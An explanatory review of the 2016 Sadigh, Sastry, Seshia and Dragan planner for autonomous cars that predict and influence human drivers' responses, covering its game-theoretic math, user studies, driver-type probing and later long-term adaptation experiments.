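# The 2016 model by Sadigh and colleagues of autonomous cars that influence human drivers

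## How robot cars treated human drivers before 2016

A self-driving car has to choose, moment by moment, how to steer and how hard to accelerate or brake, which roboticists call motion planning. This is harder when people drive the other cars, because what a person does next depends partly on what the self-driving car does. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016) proposed a planner that predicts how the car's actions will affect human drivers and uses those effects.

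Suppose a robot car on a highway must move into the next lane, where a human driver is a little way behind it. The robot car can slow down and merge behind her, or it can merge ahead of her, which works only if she brakes a little to make room. Most planners before 2016 predicted that she would carry on as she was, so the robot car merged behind her. The 2016 planner instead predicts how she would respond to each plan the robot car might follow. It then picks the plan that, given her predicted response, earns the robot car the most reward, a score for how well things go for it. If the planner predicts that she will brake, the robot car merges ahead of her. Sadigh and colleagues show the two merges side by side on a poster about the work.

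### The driver as a moving obstacle

Robot cars were already good at keeping to a lane, locating themselves, steering, braking and avoiding obstacles. Their models of other drivers were much cruder. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), lists the forecasts of other drivers' behavior that researchers had been using.

The simplest forecast, constant velocity, assumed that the other car would keep its present speed and direction. A more cautious one treated the driver as a bounded disturbance. The planner assumed that she might do anything within fixed limits and looked for a plan that would stay safe whatever she did. Other researchers collected a set of known paths and assumed that a driver would roughly follow one of them.

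Sadigh's earlier work appears in this list, under both constant velocity and bounded disturbances. In *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, Sadigh and Kapoor (2015) had called planning for the worst case "inapplicable and too conservative" and built controllers that keep the probability of breaking a safety rule below a set threshold. This made the planner less conservative about uncertainty, but it still did not model the other driver as reacting to anything.

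All these forecasts leave out the robot car's own plan. The forecast of the human's controls, u_H, stays the same whichever robot controls, u_R, the planner is considering, so the planner can forecast first and then look for a path that keeps clear of the human's car. This splits one hard problem into two easier ones. Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018), in *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, grant that the approach is physically safe but object that the resulting driving is defensive and hard for the people around the car to understand.

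### Why such a car waits

In a hypothetical merge, two human-driven cars in the target lane travel at the same speed, 30 meters apart. The robot car's planner requires a gap of 35 meters (5 for the car itself and 15 of clearance at each end). Under a constant-velocity forecast, the gap will still be 30 meters in three seconds, so the planner rejects the merge. It rejects the merge again at the next check because the gap hasn't changed. If every gap is about that size, the robot car waits until the traffic thins out or its lane ends.

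The driver at the back of the gap could add the missing 5 meters by braking gently, at about 1.1 meters per second squared, for three seconds. She has no reason to brake while the robot car stays in its lane, and the robot car stays there because it forecasts that she won't brake.

A bounded-disturbance forecast makes the problem worse. If each human driver might brake or accelerate at up to 2 meters per second squared, then after three seconds each car could be 9 meters further into the gap than constant velocity would put it (½ × 2 × 3²). A 40-meter gap that was wide enough before shrinks to 22 meters in the worst case. A set of known paths does not solve the problem either. It may well include a path on which the driver yields, but the planner has reason to choose that path only once she has begun to yield.

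At a four-way stop, a robot car waits until the other cars have clearly stopped. The human drivers see that it isn't moving and take its turn. Now the other cars are moving, so the robot car keeps waiting.

Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, describes autonomous cars that never get to merge on a highway and cars that get stuck at four-way stops. Dragan co-wrote the 2016 paper, so she has a stake in this diagnosis, but press reports from the period describe much the same problems. Richtel and Dougherty (2015), in *Google's Driverless Cars Run into Problem*, a New York Times article reposted by Rear View Safety, describe a Google car that could not get through a four-way stop in a 2009 test. It kept waiting for the human drivers to stop completely, and they kept inching forward. A news report quoted in TagTeam's *Self-Driving Cars Have Twice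 The Accidents* describes a test Cadillac that had to merge onto Interstate 395 and cross three lanes within 150 yards. Its cameras and laser sensors detected the surrounding traffic, but its software could not count on drivers to make room, and the person supervising the car took over.

These cases fit the diagnosis but don't quite prove it. The Google car was following a right-of-way rule, and a strict rule can keep a car from moving however well it predicts other drivers. With a single human driver in the next lane, as on the poster, a cautious robot car loses a few seconds and merges behind that driver. It gets stuck only when traffic is dense or other drivers take advantage of its caution.

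Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving car project, said in July 2015 that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be", according to Fortune (2015). Human drivers had run into the back of Google's cars in 12 of their 16 minor accidents, and the magazine suggested over-cautious driving as a possible cause. By then Google had programmed its cars to inch forward at four-way stops to assert their turn, while checking that other drivers were letting them go. Some robot cars were therefore already influencing human drivers before the 2016 paper, but engineers had written this maneuver by hand for four-way stops. Sadigh and colleagues wanted the car's planner to generate such maneuvers in situations where nobody had programmed one.

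Robots that move among pedestrians had the same problem. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, describes the "freezing robot problem," in which the planner rates every way forward as unsafe once a crowd is dense enough, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, proposed a model in which people and robot cooperate to avoid collisions, and tested robot navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds. The idea that people adjust to a robot was not new in 2016. Cooperation is a less natural assumption between drivers, though, since two people who want the same stretch of road have partly opposed aims. The 2016 model gives the robot car and the human driver separate aims.

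### The concepts behind the 2016 model

The model borrows its parts from control engineering and game theory, and the merge can illustrate all of them.

The *state* lists each car's two coordinates, heading and speed at one instant. The *controls* are what an agent can set directly, which for a car are steering and acceleration. The current state and both agents' controls determine the next state. The robot car can therefore control its own speed but not the gap between the cars, because the gap also depends on the human driver's controls.

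A *reward function* is a formula that scores how good a course of events is for an agent. In the merge, the robot car's score goes up as it nears the target lane and down as it comes close to another car or the edge of the road. R_R stands for the robot's total score over the planning period and R_H for the human's. The two agents have different reward functions. Dragan describes a simpler model from the same research program, in which the person and robot share one reward. The robot plans for both, as if the person were an extra set of joints it could move. This model did well in an online study where 234 people solved route puzzles with a robot, provided the robot replanned whenever the person departed from the joint plan. A shared reward would misdescribe a driver in the next lane because she has her own destination.

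*Model predictive control* means planning a few steps ahead, carrying out only the first step, then planning again. For example, a robot car plans a whole lane change, turns the wheel slightly, checks where everyone is now, and makes a new plan. Planning over a short period keeps the computation manageable, and the car's sensors have a limited range. Planners that treated drivers as obstacles also used this method. It lets a robot car correct a bad forecast after a driver does something unexpected, but it doesn't make the car's forecasts more accurate in the first place.

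Engineers can write down the robot car's reward function because they decide what the car is for, but they have to infer a human driver's from her behavior. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a way to do this. The method assumes that people act more or less to get a high reward, and it looks for a reward function under which their observed driving scores well. If a driver regularly gives up speed to keep her distance from the car in front, the method gives distance a large weight in its estimate of her reward function.

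The remaining ideas concern two agents who affect each other. The table reduces the merge to two options each, with invented rewards.

| | Human driver eases off | Human driver holds her speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot car merges ahead** | robot 3, human 2 | robot −10, human −10 |
| **Robot car merges behind** | robot 1, human 1 | robot 2, human 3 |

A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the most reward when the other agent's plan is fixed. If the robot car merges ahead of the human driver, her best response is to ease off, which gives her a reward of 2, while a near-collision would give her −10. If the car merges behind her, her best response is to hold her speed.

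In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither agent can do better by changing only its own plan. This merge has two equilibria: the robot car goes ahead while the driver slows down, or it goes behind while she keeps her speed. The robot car cannot tell from game theory which one the driver has in mind, and a wrong guess could lower its reward by 10. Dragan also argues against modeling drivers this way because computing the equilibria of a realistic driving game is intractable and people do not seem to make everyday decisions by solving games.

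A *Stackelberg game* removes the ambiguity by having a leader commit to a plan before a follower chooses the best response to it. If the robot car leads, its reward is 3 for merging ahead and 2 for merging behind, so it merges ahead. A planner that treats the driver as an obstacle considers only the right-hand column, where she holds her speed, so it merges behind. The driver's reward falls from 3 to 2 when the robot car leads. Her change in behavior is an example of *influence*, which for the 2016 model means a change in a person's behavior that the robot's plan causes and that raises the robot's reward. The person's own reward may rise or fall.

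The 2016 model assumes that the robot car leads and that the human driver won't try to, though nothing about a highway gives the robot car that role. A driver who speeds up to close the gap is also trying to lead.

In an *underactuated system*, the controller drives some parts directly and can move the others only through their link to those parts. In a crane, for example, a motor moves a trolley along a beam, and the load hangs from the trolley on a cable. A skilled operator, who knows how the load will swing, can bring it to rest over a chosen spot by moving only the trolley. In the merge, the robot car corresponds to the trolley and the human-driven car to the load. But while gravity and the cable determine how a load swings, the human driver responds by choosing what is best for her, so the planner has to compute her choice for every plan it considers.

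### Publication history

Dorsa Sadigh, Shankar Sastry, Sanjit Seshia and Anca Dragan presented the paper at Robotics: Science and Systems, a research conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in June 2016. Sadigh was then a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, advised by Sastry and Seshia.

The same four authors published a companion paper that October at IROS, a robotics conference in Daejeon, South Korea. *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues, 2016) starts from the fact that some drivers will brake to let a car in, others never will, and the robot car cannot see which kind it is dealing with. In the first paper, the robot car uses a single reward function, estimated in advance, for every driver it meets. In the companion paper, it considers several possible reward functions and acts to find out which one fits the driver.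 For instance, it might edge toward the next lane to find out whether the driver there is paying attention.

The journal version came out in *Autonomous Robots* on May 4, 2018, with Nick Landolfi as a fifth author. It combines the two conference papers, states the general problem as a game, and gives the assumptions that make the game solvable. It also adds new experiments, including tests of how the cars' starting positions affect the robot car's behavior and whether probing a driver increases the robot car's own reward. Chapters 3 and 4 of Sadigh's thesis cover the two conference papers.

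The older approach persisted after these papers came out. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, an overview by Sadigh that cites work up to 2019, still describes the common assumption in the self-driving industry as being that human drivers are moving obstacles.

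## The 2016 model: planning through the driver's predicted response

In the merge table, each agent had two options and the rewards were known. On a road, steering and acceleration vary continuously, and the robot car and the human driver each have incomplete information about the other's rewards. Sadigh's thesis begins with a two-player game that includes both complications, then simplifies it until a computer can solve it in close to real time.

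### The full game

The game's state consists of a physical part, x, which both agents can observe, and two sets of numbers, θ_R and θ_H, which determine the robot's and the human's reward functions. Neither agent can observe the other's set. Both agents choose controls at every time step, and those choices are evidence about their rewards. For instance, a driver who slows down early probably cares more about keeping her distance than about speed.

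A solution would be a pair of policies in Nash equilibrium, where a policy is a rule for what to do in every situation. Sadigh gives up on finding one partly because the computation is prohibitive even when states and controls take only a limited set of values, and no known method handles continuous ones. In the thesis, Sadigh also repeats Dragan's objection that people don't solve games in everyday tasks, and adds that it is unclear which equilibrium to select when there are several. Faster computers would help with the computation, but an equilibrium that people don't play would still be a poor forecast of their driving.

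### From the game to a planner

The first simplification separates learning from planning. Researchers estimate θ_H from recorded driving before the robot car interacts with any human drivers, and the planner then treats the estimate as the true value.

The second uses model predictive control to shorten the game to a planning period of N time steps. If r_R is the robot's reward at a single step, its total over the planning period is

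R_R(x, u_R, u_H) = r_R(x(1), u_R(1), u_H(1)) + … + r_R(x(N), u_R(N), u_H(N)).

Here x is the state when planning starts, and u_R and u_H are the two agents' controls over all N steps. The states in between follow from the dynamics:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u_R(t), u_H(t)).

In the simulator, f treats each car as a moving point whose speed and heading determine how its position changes. Its heading changes at a rate equal to its speed times the steering input, and its speed changes at a rate equal to the acceleration input minus a friction term. The starting state and the two plans therefore determine every later state, so R_R needs no other inputs.

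Two agents who anticipate each other would still have to find an equilibrium over this shorter period, so the third simplification changes the model of the human. She extrapolates the robot car's plan from what it has done so far, then computes her best response to that plan. Sadigh then assumes that her extrapolation is exactly right. Her predicted controls are

u_H*(x, u_R) = argmax over u_H of R_H(x, u_R, u_H),

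where "argmax" means the choice of u_H that makes R_H largest. The robot's problem is

u_R* = argmax over u_R of R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(x, u_R)).

A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle solves nearly the same problem, but it uses a fixed forecast of the driver's actions instead of u_H*(x, u_R).

The human driver cannot see a plan stored in the robot car's computer. Sadigh replies that the planning period is short enough for the driver to extrapolate the car's course. This is plausible over a fraction of a second, when a car's speed and heading largely determine where it will be. In *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018) call the assumption "hardly realistic for anything other than very short planning horizons". Sadigh, Sastry and Dragan, three of the four people behind the 2016 model, co-wrote that paper and so accepted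 this limit.

In the model, the human driver also treats the robot car's plan as fixed. This leaves out drivers who try to make the robot car respond to them, such as one who speeds up to close a gap. Sadigh concedes that the model "would certainly not work well in adversarial scenarios" but argues that it is still useful in day-to-day driving.

### In what sense the system is underactuated

The robot directly controls u_R and can affect u_H only through the human's response. Substituting u_H* for u_H leaves a system whose only input is u_R, so the game becomes a planning problem for one agent.

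The crane comparison also fails on timing, because a load responds to what the trolley has already done, while the human driver in the model responds to the robot car's whole plan. Her controls at the first step can therefore depend on the robot car's planned action at the last step. In their survey of the field, *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*, Lin and Tian (2025) note that solving her optimization problem inside the robot's own is hard in real time.

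### In what sense it is a Stackelberg game

The robot car leads only within one planning period, because it isn't committed to its planned controls, u_R. It replans after every step, so the human driver may be responding to later planned steps the car never takes.

Fisac and colleagues use a different kind of Stackelberg game for their longer-range planning. At each step, the human observes the current state and the robot car's current action, then responds. She doesn't need to know the car's plan seconds in advance, and she can consider how her own action will affect what it does later. This is closer to how two drivers negotiate a merge, but it takes much more computation. To solve the game over five seconds, Fisac and colleagues had to reduce the full state of the two cars from eight numbers to three or four, such as the distance between the cars along the road and their relative speed.

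### Computing the influence

To avoid trying plans at random, the planner computes a gradient, which gives the rate at which R_R changes as each number in u_R changes. The human's response changes too, so the gradient has two terms:

dR_R/du_R = ∂R_R/∂u_R + (∂R_R/∂u_H)(∂u_H*/∂u_R).

The first term is the direct effect of changing the robot's plan while the human's stays fixed. The second is the indirect effect through her response, which is how much her controls affect the robot's reward multiplied by how much they change when the robot's plan changes. A planner that treats her as an obstacle leaves out the second term.

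The difficult part is ∂u_H*/∂u_R, because u_H* is the result of an optimization and has no ready formula. Sadigh obtains it by implicit differentiation. At the human's best response, no small change in her controls would raise her reward, so the derivative of her reward with respect to her controls is zero:

∂R_H/∂u_H = 0 at u_H = u_H*(x, u_R).

This remains true as u_R changes, because she always moves to her new best response. Differentiating both sides with respect to u_R therefore gives

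(∂²R_H/∂u_H²)(∂u_H*/∂u_R) + ∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R = 0,

and solving for the human's response gives

∂u_H*/∂u_R = −[∂²R_H/∂u_H²]⁻¹ [∂²R_H/∂u_H∂u_R].

The second bracket measures how the robot's plan changes what the human gains by adjusting her controls. The first bracket contains the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply her reward falls away from its peak. If it falls sharply, she strongly prefers what she is already doing and the robot car can change her actions only a little, whereas a small change in its plan can have a large effect if she is almost indifferent between nearby options.

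The derivation differentiates R_H twice, so R_H must be smooth. The driver's best response must also be an unconstrained optimum. If she is already braking as hard as her car allows, the formula may wrongly predict that she will brake harder. Finally, the Hessian must be invertible, which rules out a reward that is completely flat in some direction around her best response.

Even when these conditions hold, the formula describes only how the driver responds to small changes in the car's plan. If a slightly bolder merge would make her speed past instead of yielding, the slope at the more cautious plan would not predict this.

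### Searching for a plan

The planner starts with a candidate u_R, solves for the human's best response and computes the gradient. It then adjusts u_R to raise R_R and repeats until small adjustments no longer help. The planner chooses the adjustments with L-BFGS, a standard method that approximates the reward's curvature as it goes. This usually takes far fewer steps than following the gradient alone.

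The search finds a local optimum, a plan that is better than those near it. Merging ahead of the human driver and merging behind her can both be local optima, because the plans in between bring the cars too close together. A search that starts near "merge behind" may end there even if merging ahead would give the robot car a higher reward. The leader in the merge table compared both options and picked the better one, but this planner may examine only one of them.

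### A worked example

The following illustration uses invented reward functions and reduces each plan to one number. Let r be how hard the robot car pushes into the human's lane and h how hard she presses forward. Their rewards are

R_H = −(h − 1)² − (h + r)²

R_R = −h² − r².

The human would like h to be 1, but the second term in her reward penalizes pressing forward more heavily when the robot car pushes in. The robot car's reward is higher when she holds back, and also when the car does not push.

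Her reward is highest where its derivative, −2(h − 1) − 2(h + r), is zero, which gives h* = (1 − r)/2. Each unit increase in r therefore lowers h* by half a unit, a slope of −1/2. The general formula gives the same slope. The second derivative of R_H with respect to h is −4 and the cross derivative is −2, so the slope is −(−4)⁻¹(−2) = −1/2.

A robot car that treats h as fixed has no reason to push, so it picks r = 0. The human responds with h = 0.5, and the robot's score is −0.25. A robot car that accounts for its influence on h can improve its score by pushing a little. At r = 0 the direct term of its gradient is zero, but the influence term is (−2 × 0.5) × (−1/2) = 0.5, so the car raises r until the two terms cancel at r = 0.2. The human then chooses h = 0.4, and the robot's score improves to −0.20.

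The human's reward falls from −0.50 to −0.72. The robot's reward function has no term for her reward, so this loss doesn't affect the robot's choice.

If the driver doesn't anticipate the push and keeps h at 0.5, the robot car that planned on influencing her gets a score of −0.29. It would have scored higher if it had ignored its influence on her.

### When the driver does not respond as predicted

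Fisac and colleagues found a more serious version of this problem in simulation. Their planner combined a detailed half-second plan with an estimate, from the simplified five-second game, of how well things would go afterwards. In one test, the robot car started behind a human driver in the next lane and had to merge ahead of her. With the influence term set to zero, it overtook her and then merged. With the term included, it tried to merge before passing her, and the cars collided.

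The term also made the car more aggressive in an overtaking test, which Fisac and colleagues attribute to the assumption that the human will make way in advance. It made no difference in other situations. Because it also took a lot of computation, they left it out of their main experiments.

The simulated driver could accurately predict the robot car's path for the next half second, the full length of the detailed plan. A short planning period was therefore not enough to prevent the collision. This is only indirect evidence about the 2016 planner, because that planner had no estimate of longer-term value to favor the merge.

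Fisac and colleagues also extended the detailed plan to two seconds, without the five-second game, and tested it behind a simulated driver who kept to a slow 24 meters per second. At every step, the planner predicted that she would accelerate as hard as she could for the next second. She didn't, and the robot car had to brake abruptly. The team tried several starting guesses in case the search was getting stuck in local optima, but the car still couldn't overtake, even when the simulated driver was given its plan.

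Keeping the planning period short also has a drawback. With only the half-second plan and no influence term, the robot car passed the driver in the merging test but never moved into her lane. In the overtaking test, it sped up, then braked and stayed behind her. Sadigh lists a longer planning period among the things the 2016 model would need before use on real roads, but a longer one makes it less believable that the human can foresee the plan.

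### The learned driver reward

The planner's predictions are only as good as its estimate of R_H. Sadigh writes the human's reward at each step as a weighted sum, r_H = w · φ, where φ is a list of features of the situation and w is a list of weights. The researchers chose five features by hand:

| Feature | How the model represents it |
|---|---|
| Distance to the edge of the road | A bell-shaped function, c₁ exp(−c₂d²), where d is the distance and c₁ and c₂ set the height and width |
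| Distance to the middle of the lane | A similar bell-shaped function |
| Speed | (v − v_max)², where v_max is the speed limit |
| Heading | How closely the car's direction matches the road's |
| Distance to the robot car | A bell-shaped function stretched along the robot car's heading |

Inverse reinforcement learning supplies the weights. The version used here follows the principle of maximum entropy, which makes driving with a higher reward exponentially more probable:

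P(u_H | x, w) = exp(R_H(x, u_R, u_H)) / ∫ exp(R_H(x, u_R, ũ_H)) dũ_H.

The integral runs over everything the driver could have done, ũ_H, so that the probabilities add up to one. A course of driving that scores one point higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely under the model. This allows for a driver who makes small mistakes, since a slightly worse choice is less likely but not impossible. The fitting procedure searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

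The planner drops this allowance and plans as if the driver were certain to choose the single best response it predicts. Sadigh and colleagues name planning with a range of possible responses as a next step.

The recorded driving came from one person in a simulator, who shared the road with several robot cars on precomputed routes. Those cars couldn't react to the driver, so any attempt to make them yield would have failed. The recordings therefore suit a model in which the human only follows, but they can't show whether the same person would try to lead if the other car could respond.

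Using one reward function for every driver is also a strong assumption, since even the same driver may behave differently when distracted. The companion paper relaxes this assumption by estimating the driver's type during the encounter.

In *Verifying Robustness of Human-Aware Autonomous Cars*, a version of the thesis's sixth chapter, Sadigh, Sastry and Seshia (2019) ask how wrong the learned reward function can be before a collision becomes possible. They fix the robot's plan and consider every reward function within a distance δ of the learned one. Among the human controls that would be optimal under any of these functions, they search for those that are worst for the robot. In simulation, a collision became possible at δ = 0.11 for a lane change and at 0.025 for an intersection. After asking a person to choose between pairs of trajectories 100 times, they set δ at 0.1, with a stated confidence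 level of 0.74. This estimate is just below the lane-change threshold but above the intersection threshold, so it implies that only the lane change was safe.

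## Tests with human drivers, 2016 to 2025

To test whether people respond as the planner predicts, the 2016 team recruited ten licensed drivers, each with at least two years of experience. The drivers used a steering wheel and pedals to drive a car in a two-dimensional simulator, where they shared the road with a robot car.

### The 2016 user study

The researchers varied the robot car's reward function. In the control condition, it resembled the one they had learned from human driving. In the experimental condition, they added a term for something they wanted the human driver to do. To slow her down, for example, they added the negative of her squared speed. Sadigh reports the results for three situations:

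| What the added term rewarded | What the robot car did | Result compared with the control condition |
|---|---|---|
| A slower human driver | Merged in front of her | Her squared speed was lower: F(1, 160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001 |
| A human driver further to the left, or further to the right | Blocked two lanes, leaving her the third | She moved in the rewarded direction: F(2, 227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001 |
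| A human driver who crosses an intersection first | Backed up slightly | More drivers crossed first: χ²(1, 129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001 |

These effects are far too large to be chance variation in how the ten people drove, but it is less clear how far they generalize to other drivers. The second number in parentheses in an F test reflects how many observations the analysis used to estimate random variation. It would have been 9 for the speed test and 18 for the lane test if the analysis had used one average per driver in each condition. Values of 160 and 227 mean that the analysis counted at least 16 and 22 observations per driver.

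Repeated observations measure how these ten people behave precisely but give little information about how much drivers differ from one another. Even if all ten had responded as intended, about a quarter of all drivers might not respond at all. If only 74% of drivers responded, about 5% of random samples of ten would still contain only responders (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05).

Sadigh also compared the drivers with a simulated driver who behaved exactly as the planner predicted. The real drivers responded as intended, though not exactly like the simulated driver. In the slowing test, they kept gaining speed in the control condition and braked when the robot car merged in front of them. The planner's model therefore predicted the direction of their response correctly, at least for these maneuvers.

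### Influence without a reward for it

In all three tests, the researchers wrote the human's behavior into the robot's reward function. In the merge example, by contrast, the human driver's braking was only a means to the robot car's own goal. Sadigh and colleagues also describe this kind of influence, writing that their car may merge in front of a human driver "to reach its own goal faster". In the thesis, the case where the robot car's only task is to reach its destination quickly is one of the simulations.

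A simulated driver who maximizes the reward function the planner uses to predict her will respond much as the planner expects. The simulation therefore shows that a robot car with an ordinary goal will influence a driver if its model of her is right, but it can't show that the car would gain anything from trying this on a real person.

*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* distinguishes two results: a robot car drives more efficiently when it plans for how a human driver will respond to it than when it treats her as a moving obstacle, and it can influence her in specific ways, such as getting her to change lanes. The ten-driver study tested only the second. Sadigh's chapter summary does not separate them. It credits the planner with both changing human behavior and reaching the robot's goal more efficiently, then adds that the user study supports the simulations.

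### The car that backs up

The maneuver at the intersection got the most attention. In Nextgov's *These Robots Act Differently When You're Around* (2016), Dragan calls it "really cool and a bit counterintuitive". The robot car rolls back a little, making it obvious that the car isn't about to go, and the human driver goes. The researchers hadn't expected this.

The researchers had given the robot car a reward for getting the human driver to cross the intersection first, and its planner found a way to do so. Nobody programmed the car to signal, and the model does not represent communication. The human's learned reward function penalizes being close to the robot car, so the penalty for driving through the intersection shrinks as the robot car backs away. Dragan told Nextgov that the planner had carried over a pattern from highway driving, where people speed up when they have more room.

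Dragan also said that backing up lowers the danger of a collision even compared with staying put. The user study would have needed a third condition, with a stationary car, to test whether backing up also gets more people to go first than staying put does. In the control condition, the robot car usually drove through the intersection first, so the result shows that drivers go first more often when the robot car backs up than when it drives through. A robot car that waited might have gotten as many drivers to go first.

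### Probing a driver to find out her type

In the companion paper, Sadigh and colleagues had the robot car keep a *belief*, which is a probability for each of two types of driver, attentive and distracted. They made the distracted type by reducing the weight on avoiding collisions in the learned reward function.

If b(θ) is the current probability of type θ, the robot car updates it after seeing the human's controls:

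b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · P(u_H | x, u_R, θ).

P has the same form as in the maximum-entropy learning method, but uses each driver type's own reward function. If a driver brakes when the robot car edges toward her, she is more likely to be attentive, because the distracted type gains less from braking.

The new ingredient is a reward for learning about her. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a belief is:

H(b) = −Σ b(θ) log b(θ).

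With two types and logarithms to base 2, entropy is 1 bit when the types are equally likely and 0 when the robot car is certain. In the thesis's version, the robot car's reward at each step becomes

r_R + λ[H(b) − H(b′)],

where λ sets how much a reduction in uncertainty is worth compared with ordinary driving goals. The researchers chose λ by experiment.

Suppose the robot car initially assigns equal probability to the human driver being attentive or distracted. In this invented example, an attentive driver brakes with probability 0.9 if the robot car nudges toward the next lane, and a distracted one with probability 0.2. If the driver brakes, the probability that she is attentive rises to 0.82, and if she doesn't, it falls to 0.11. The nudge lowers the expected entropy from 1 bit to 0.60 bits, which adds an expected 0.40λ to the reward. If the robot car stays in its lane and both types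 keep driving as before, the probabilities don't change and this term adds nothing.

In simulation, the planner produced three kinds of probe: nudging toward a driver's lane, braking lightly in front of her, and inching into an intersection. The researchers then tried these on eight licensed drivers aged 21 to 26, who paid attention to the road in some drives and played a game on a phone in others.

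On average, the robot car estimated the probability that the driver was attentive at 0.66 when she was and 0.34 when she was playing the game. Probing improved these estimates for both kinds of driver, compared with a robot car that only watched (p < 0.0001). However, the analysis included time as a variable, so each drive supplied many closely related readings, which makes the evidence from eight people look much stronger than it is.

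The robot car also adjusted its probes to the driver. On the highway, it moved back into its lane if she was distracted. At the intersection, it stopped and sometimes backed up to give her space. The reversing here came from a reward that combined probing with avoiding collisions and had no term for getting her to go first.

In another simulation, the robot car slowed down and moved aside to test whether a driver wanted to merge into its lane. She completed her merge sooner, although the car's reward function gave no reward for helping her.

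The experiments also revealed a problem with the robot car's nominal reward function, which traded off safety against reaching a goal. Sadigh reports that the robot car sometimes came dangerously close to the human's car and that there were "even collisions". It also sometimes left the road or swung from side to side in its lane. An ordinary robot car would have this kind of reward function, so these failures matter for the claim that useful influence will arise without a special reward for it. An engineer would first have to balance progress and safety correctly.

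In the companion paper, Sadigh and colleagues assume that a driver's type stays the same throughout an encounter. They acknowledge that probing might change how someone drives, for instance by making a defensive driver more aggressive. They also had not tested how people feel about being probed.

### Drivers who meet the same car again

The 2016 statistics compare reward functions but don't compare a driver's early encounters with her later ones. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) does, using an experiment the team had already published in a 2023 conference paper. The experiment considerably changed the understanding of how autonomous cars influence drivers.

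Their participants met a robot car 36 times, 12 times each on a highway, at an intersection and at a roundabout. The robot car used the same kind of Stackelberg planner as the 2016 model and treated every encounter as a new game. Its reward increased as the human driver slowed down, and decreased if the cars collided.

Forty-five people took part online. They watched the start of each encounter in an animation, then chose from a menu whether to yield or try to pass. Another ten drove in a simulator with a wheel and pedals. Everyone earned points for making progress, staying on the road and avoiding collisions, and the planner used this score as its model of the human's reward function. An error in that function is therefore less likely to explain the results than it would have been in 2016, when the function was learned.

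At first, people often yielded. By the end, the online participants passed the robot car more often, and the in-person drivers got further along the road in the same time. The table compares the first encounter with the last. Negative values mean the robot car had less influence at the end.

| Setting | Online: choice to yield or pass (45 people) | In person: distance traveled (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
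| Highway | Z = −4.583, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −2.4, p < 0.05 |
| Intersection | Z = −3.838, p < 0.001 | t(9) = −3.1, p < 0.05 |
| Roundabout | Z = −1.155, p = 0.248 | t(9) = −5.6, p < 0.001 |
| All three | Z = −5.798, p < 0.001 | t(29) = −5.952, p < 0.001 |

The roundabout was an exception only in the online study. Online participants rarely yielded there even at the start, perhaps because they thought they had the right of way, so the robot car's influence could not decline much. Among the in-person drivers, the statistical evidence of change was strongest at the roundabout.

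The in-person test counts each driver once in each setting, which is why the number in parentheses is 9, one less than the number of drivers. This avoids inflating the sample size, though ten people is still a small group. Sagheb and colleagues first had the drivers practice without any robot cars until they consistently reached expert-level scores. This makes it more likely that the drivers were learning about the robot car, not just getting better at using the simulator.

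The experiment was a hard test for the planner because the human earned points for speed and the robot car earned reward for slowing her down. Sadigh had already conceded that the model would fail in adversarial situations. An ordinary merge involves less conflict, and a driver who loses half a second may not bother to work out how to regain it. But the robot car had much the same aim in the 2016 slowing test, so its success there may have depended on the drivers' inexperience with it.

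Twelve encounters in quick succession are also unlike normal traffic, where a driver seldom meets the same car twice. But if thousands of cars run the same software, a driver could encounter it every day.

### A model of a driver who adapts

Sagheb and colleagues trace the loss of influence to the *static human model*, in which a person always responds to the same robot behavior in the same way. Even after a driver refuses to yield, a planner with a static model predicts that she will yield the next time.

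Their alternative adds two hidden quantities. One is the driver's current strategy, z, such as driving defensively. The other, written here as ρ, is the set of rules by which she changes strategy in response to the robot car. Both can change after each step:

u_H = π(x, z)

z′ = g_s(x, u_R, u_H, z, ρ)

ρ′ = g_l(x, u_R, u_H, ρ).

In the first line, her controls depend on the physical state and her strategy. In the second, her strategy changes with what the robot car does. For example, she may become defensive after it merges in front of her. In the third, the way she reacts can also change, but more slowly. After several such merges, she may start to accelerate when she sees the car coming.

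The robot car can observe x but has to infer z and ρ from her driving. This makes planning a *mixed-observability Markov decision process*, in which the planner observes part of the state and keeps a belief about the rest. Merging may teach the driver not to yield later, an effect the 2016 planner could not represent, so the robot car may do better by not merging this time.

The 2016 model is a special case that drops ρ and sets z equal to the robot car's plan, which the human is assumed to know in advance. The general problem is much harder to solve and quickly becomes intractable as the number of hidden quantities grows. Sagheb and colleagues used an approximate method for the driving experiments and a much simpler one for a drone.

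They first tested the full framework on simulated drivers over 100 encounters. A simulated driver began to lead if the robot car had merged in front of her in more than three of the last six encounters, and went back to following after a crash. The adaptive planner slowed these drivers more than the Stackelberg planner did, and had fewer collisions. But its model already allowed for drivers switching between leading and following, and real people can adapt in ways the model doesn't include.

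### The adaptive model with people

The drone experiment had 11 participants, who walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks for a tower while a drone crossed their path. Each person had 25 encounters with a Stackelberg drone and 25 with a drone that used the simplified adaptive method. The researchers measured how long the drone spent reversing to let the person pass.

The simplified method rewards the drone for increasing the person's uncertainty about what the drone is trying to do, whereas the 2016 probing method rewarded the robot car for reducing its own uncertainty about the human. Both methods measure uncertainty as entropy. In practice, the drone switched at random between a cautious style and a bold one, in which it gave way only when the person was very close.

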